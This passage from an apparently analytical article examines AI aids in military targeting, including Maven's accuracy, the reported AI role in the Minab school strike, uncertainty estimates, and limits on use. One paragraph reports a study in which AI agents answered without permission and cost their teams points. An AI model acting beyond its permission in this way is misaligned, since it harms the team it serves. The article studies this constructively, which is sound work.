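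An accurate uncertainty estimate would have had to account for how rare real threats were. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false missile labels along with the nine true ones. A "missile" label would therefore be wrong 31% of the time, which the crew could not learn from the radar track alone.

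Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, is roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The current version may well be more accurate.

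A figure below 30% presumably includes tanks that the software failed to detect. Neither aid helps with those, because the software gives no explanation or confidence figure for an object it hasn't detected. The figures also cover only one of Maven's functions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the US military also used Maven to combine data from many sources, choose which unit should strike a target and generate plans for the attack. Those plans can be bad even if the software has identified every tank correctly.

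In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning in DASH 2, the second of its experiments on human-machine teams for battle management. It reported that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, later said that not all the options were viable.

If people produce three options for a problem, software that produces 30 times as many would give them 90. Reading each for ten seconds would take 15 minutes, without looking at any explanations. The software would save time only if people examined a few of the options, and they would then depend on it to choose which ones. An uncertainty estimate could help with that choice if it reflected whether a plan would work. The experiment's published figures for speed and number of options don't show whether people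 would have noticed an unworkable plan.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

The US has not published a finding on the cause. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released the report by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

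The most detailed account of AI's role comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon investigation. In the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they describe an accumulation of smaller errors, including outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Several other outlets attribute the same account to Bloomberg, so their reports don't confirm it independently.

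According to this account, a central military database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The old classification went into Maven, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* adds that it is unclear why they expected this, and that analysts, lawyers and commanders still took part in the review.

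Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

Earlier reports gave AI a smaller role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human work of collecting intelligence and compiling target lists. These accounts are partly compatible with the later one, because people may have made the original mistake and then relied on software to catch it.

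It is not established that an AI system chose the school as a target by itself, or that Maven malfunctioned. These accounts also do not show whether Maven displayed an explanation or an uncertainty estimate for the site, or whether either would have changed the decision. Until the Pentagon investigators' report is public, it will remain unclear how much weight they give to AI compared with the other causes.

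If the officials' account is right, ordinary explanations and uncertainty estimates would probably have helped little. An explanation could have accurately cited the database entry listing the site as military. An uncertainty estimate based on that entry could have been low because the entry was clear, even though it was wrong. It would have been more useful to show when someone last confirmed how people were using the site, and to warn staff if newer images didn't match the entry. Staff also seem to have thought that Maven performed a check that it didn't, a mistake that a single sentence in a briefing could have corrected.

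### Testing, training, slower decisions and limits on use

These cases support the rival view that better displays are the wrong priority, because no display can substitute for keeping the target database current. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and calls for reform and accountability in the US military.

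Slower decisions would probably have helped more at Minab than either aid, and a building that has stood in the same place for years can wait for another check. The US struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had only days for work that had previously taken weeks or months. If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets in three days without stopping, it would have had about four minutes for each. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer.

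The Patriot crew couldn't wait, because a commander who delays against a real missile may lose the battery. Slowing down is an option mainly for fixed targets and planned attacks. For urgent decisions, more of the work has to happen in advance, through measures that don't depend on someone reading an explanation in under a minute. Training the crew to recognise false alarms, testing the missile classification against friendly flight paths and ensuring the battery could contact its headquarters would all have addressed problems identified in the British summary.

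Limits on use can be even simpler. If the figures for Maven were accurate, soldiers who identify tanks correctly 84% of the time should not rely on it in snow, and a written rule would be enough. The rule would reduce coverage, since the software can process far more images than people can. Soldiers could still use it in snow to find images worth examining, as long as they didn't treat an empty result as evidence that no tanks were there.

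The trivia tournament offers some evidence on switching AI off. In another part of the game, AI agents could answer without permission and lose points for their team, but teams could mute them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. However, 73% of muting decisions came later than the best moment, often after the agent had already lost points. Players also found out immediately when an agent was wrong, but an analyst may not find out so quickly.

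Software could apply such limits itself. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) model a team in which the AI's authority $U$ changes according to

$$\dot{U} = k_1 T + k_2 S - k_3 \sigma$$

where $T$ is trust, $S$ is how well the person and the AI agree about the situation, and $\sigma$ is uncertainty in the environment. They simulated a team that had an hour to weigh the military benefit of an attack against harm to civilians, with explanations and confidence bounds from the AI. The balance was acceptable for about 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed faster than the system could reduce the AI's authority in an orderly way. The simulation had no human participants, so the collapse follows from the equations and says little about real teams. It does suggest that designers should test how a limit behaves when conditions change quickly, and not only whether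 it eventually takes effect.

Requiring a person to approve each decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several people reviewed the target at Minab, and the missiles still hit a school.

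The rival view is strongest for errors that someone could have foreseen, such as a classifier that fails in snow or a database entry that nobody has checked for years. It is weaker for D, because testing can't include camouflage that doesn't exist yet, and a rule against using the classifier on unfamiliar vehicles requires some way to recognise them. An uncertainty estimate could flag these vehicles without the analyst having to interpret it, if the software withheld the label when uncertainty exceeded a tested threshold. Explanations are harder to justify at that speed, because someone has to read them and notice what is wrong.
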